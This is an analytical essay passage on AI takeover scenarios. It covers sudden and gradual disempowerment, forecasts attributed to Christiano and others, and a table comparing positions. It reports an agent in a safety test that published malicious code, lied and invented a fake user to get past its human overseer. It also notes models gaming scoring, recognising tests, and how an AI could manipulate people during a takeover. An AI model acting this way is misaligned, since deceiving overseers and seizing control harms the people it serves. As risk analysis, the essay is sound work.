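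Grace also doubts that intelligence beats other advantages, such as money, allies and a good reputation. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a political force. Grace argues that human ability varies a lot, in response to the objection that people are too similar in intelligence for these comparisons to be informative. In chess, for example, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst.

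The chess example also supports the other side. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. When skill alone decides a contest, a gap as wide as the range of human skill is overwhelming. But chess players start with equal pieces, and even a perfect player can't win with only a king. An AI without property, legal rights or control of any machinery would start in a similar position, unless its owners gave it those things or it could steal them.

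Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance, though Grace guesses that most of the tasks that matter leave plenty. A small advantage may be enough to win a direct contest, but if both sides have AI, their improvements may cancel out.

### How people could lose control by degrees

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a takeover that needs no plot by any AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

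AI could remove the second reason and weaken the first:

1. Machines become better or cheaper than people at one kind of work after another. Companies that insist on human workers and human decisions lose business to companies that don't.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Most people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. They lose a reason to educate citizens and keep them content, much as some oil-rich states pay little attention to people they hardly tax.
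4. Machines take over policing, soldiering and administration. Rulers no longer depend on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, and protests become easier to predict and suppress.
5. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose ground as they did, but one that machines spread has no such limit.
6. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. AI companies can use their wealth to lobby against restrictions, while citizens have less money and less bargaining power to oppose them.

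Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people would then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them.

The process could end in two ways. People might live comfortably but have no say in where society goes. Or AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and materials until people could no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) focuses on how the loss of paid work could lead to the second outcome, and classifies this kind of risk as unintentional.

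### How much work machines would have to take over

A gradual takeover requires less skill from AI than a takeover by a superintelligence, but across more kinds of work. A machine can replace most accountants without beating the best one if it is good enough and much cheaper. But replacing accountants, programmers and translators isn't enough if society still depends on other work that people do.

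Suppose machines do 90% of a country's work. A general strike could still stop everything, including the machines, if the remaining tasks include repairing the power grid, but it would only be a nuisance if those tasks all provide luxuries. People as a group therefore keep some power until machines can do nearly all the *essential* work. Most individuals could lose their power much sooner, because only the repair crews could threaten such a strike, and they might bargain only for themselves.

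This makes the forecast sensitive to the jobs that are hardest to automate, many of which are physical, and to adoption, since machines replace workers only if people use them. But the replacements don't have to happen at the same time or involve the same AI system, so uneven progress is more likely to delay a gradual takeover than to prevent it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People would notice that they were losing influence, disagree about what it meant and organise against it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they expect it to do.

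Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies and states that hold back will lose to rivals that don't. That is convincing for a single company in a competitive market, but less so for governments acting together. Most states have given up chemical weapons, even though each could gain an advantage by secretly keeping them. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end, though it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Opposition would have its best chance early, while the economy still needed the protesters.

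### Superiority does not imply a motive

An AI could be better than people at everything and still do nothing to take control. Stockfish, for example, beats every human chess player and does nothing except play chess. But superior ability doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton calls being intelligent and wanting what people want "two very different things".

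The standard argument for expecting AI to have a motive for takeover is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Grace replies that something can help without being worth the effort. For example, people don't try to rule the universe to find romance, even though it might help. This reply depends on takeover being difficult, so it gets weaker as AI gets stronger. Superiority in nearly all domains could therefore remove a practical reason for an AI not to act on a motive for takeover, though it doesn't create the motive.

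Grace also suggested that companies might mostly want tools that answer requests rather than AI that pursues goals. Companies now sell agents that work towards a goal for days. But these agents might not pursue the kind of long-term goal that controlling the world would help them achieve.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems would run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person fighting the US military. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover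 risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

His reason is that training rewards a model for a high score, which is not the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring. His example, as Field describes it, is a British government safety test in which a Claude agent published malicious code to complete a challenge. When the human in charge of the software got in the way, the agent lied and invented a second user to support its request.

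Nothing in that account suggests that the agent had any goal beyond completing the challenge. It is therefore good evidence that an AI can deceive people without seeking power, but poor evidence that AI systems do seek it. A much more capable system might treat human control as another obstacle to a high score. Testing may not reveal this in advance, because models can recognise some tests and change their behaviour.

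Christiano's short-term forecast depends heavily on the claim that AI will outperform humans in nearly all domains. In his interview with Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence will exist within a year. He put the risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as worrying mainly about the automation of AI research, the self-improvement loop.

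Suppose the full-speed risk is 15% and all of it comes through superintelligence. Superintelligence would then lead to a takeover within the year about 45% of the time. Someone who accepted that 45% but gave superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving in time would put the risk at about 2%. This person and someone who put the risk at 15% would agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be and disagree mostly about how soon it will arrive.

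The takeover Christiano describes also relies on influencing people. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he says that an AI could recruit human allies, set opponents against each other and confuse the public about whether an AI or a government was to blame. This may require less skill than it seems to, because making a crisis more confusing is much easier than predicting exactly how a country will respond to it.

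### What each position implies for takeover

| If this position is right | A sudden takeover | A gradual takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will surpass people almost everywhere | AI will have the ability, but may have no motive | Possible once machines are also cheap and in wide use |
| No machine can match human intelligence | Still possible if a few superior abilities are enough | Unlikely if the work left to people is essential |
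| Social problems do not yield to greater intelligence | Harder, because plans depend on people's reactions | Still possible |
| Institutions set the limits | Harder where people control access, but less so inside AI companies | Slower, with more time to resist |

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine cannot reproduce the human mind. This does less to rule out a takeover than the title suggests, because a machine might be able to break into computers and design weapons without reproducing the mind. Their stronger argument is that nobody can model a society well enough to control it. That makes a long and detailed plan unlikely to work, though human plotters have seized power without any such model.

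The difficulty of social problems offers only partial protection against an AI takeover, because taking power doesn't require solving them. A general can take over a country without knowing how to end poverty there. People may also hand decisions to AI because it is fast and cheap, even if its answers to these problems are no better than their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position applies most directly to gradual takeover, because each step requires somebody to adopt AI. If hospitals, courts and armies take decades to change, people have decades to notice what they are losing. A sudden takeover could begin inside an AI company, where the newest models already do much of the research and no outside institution has to approve their use.
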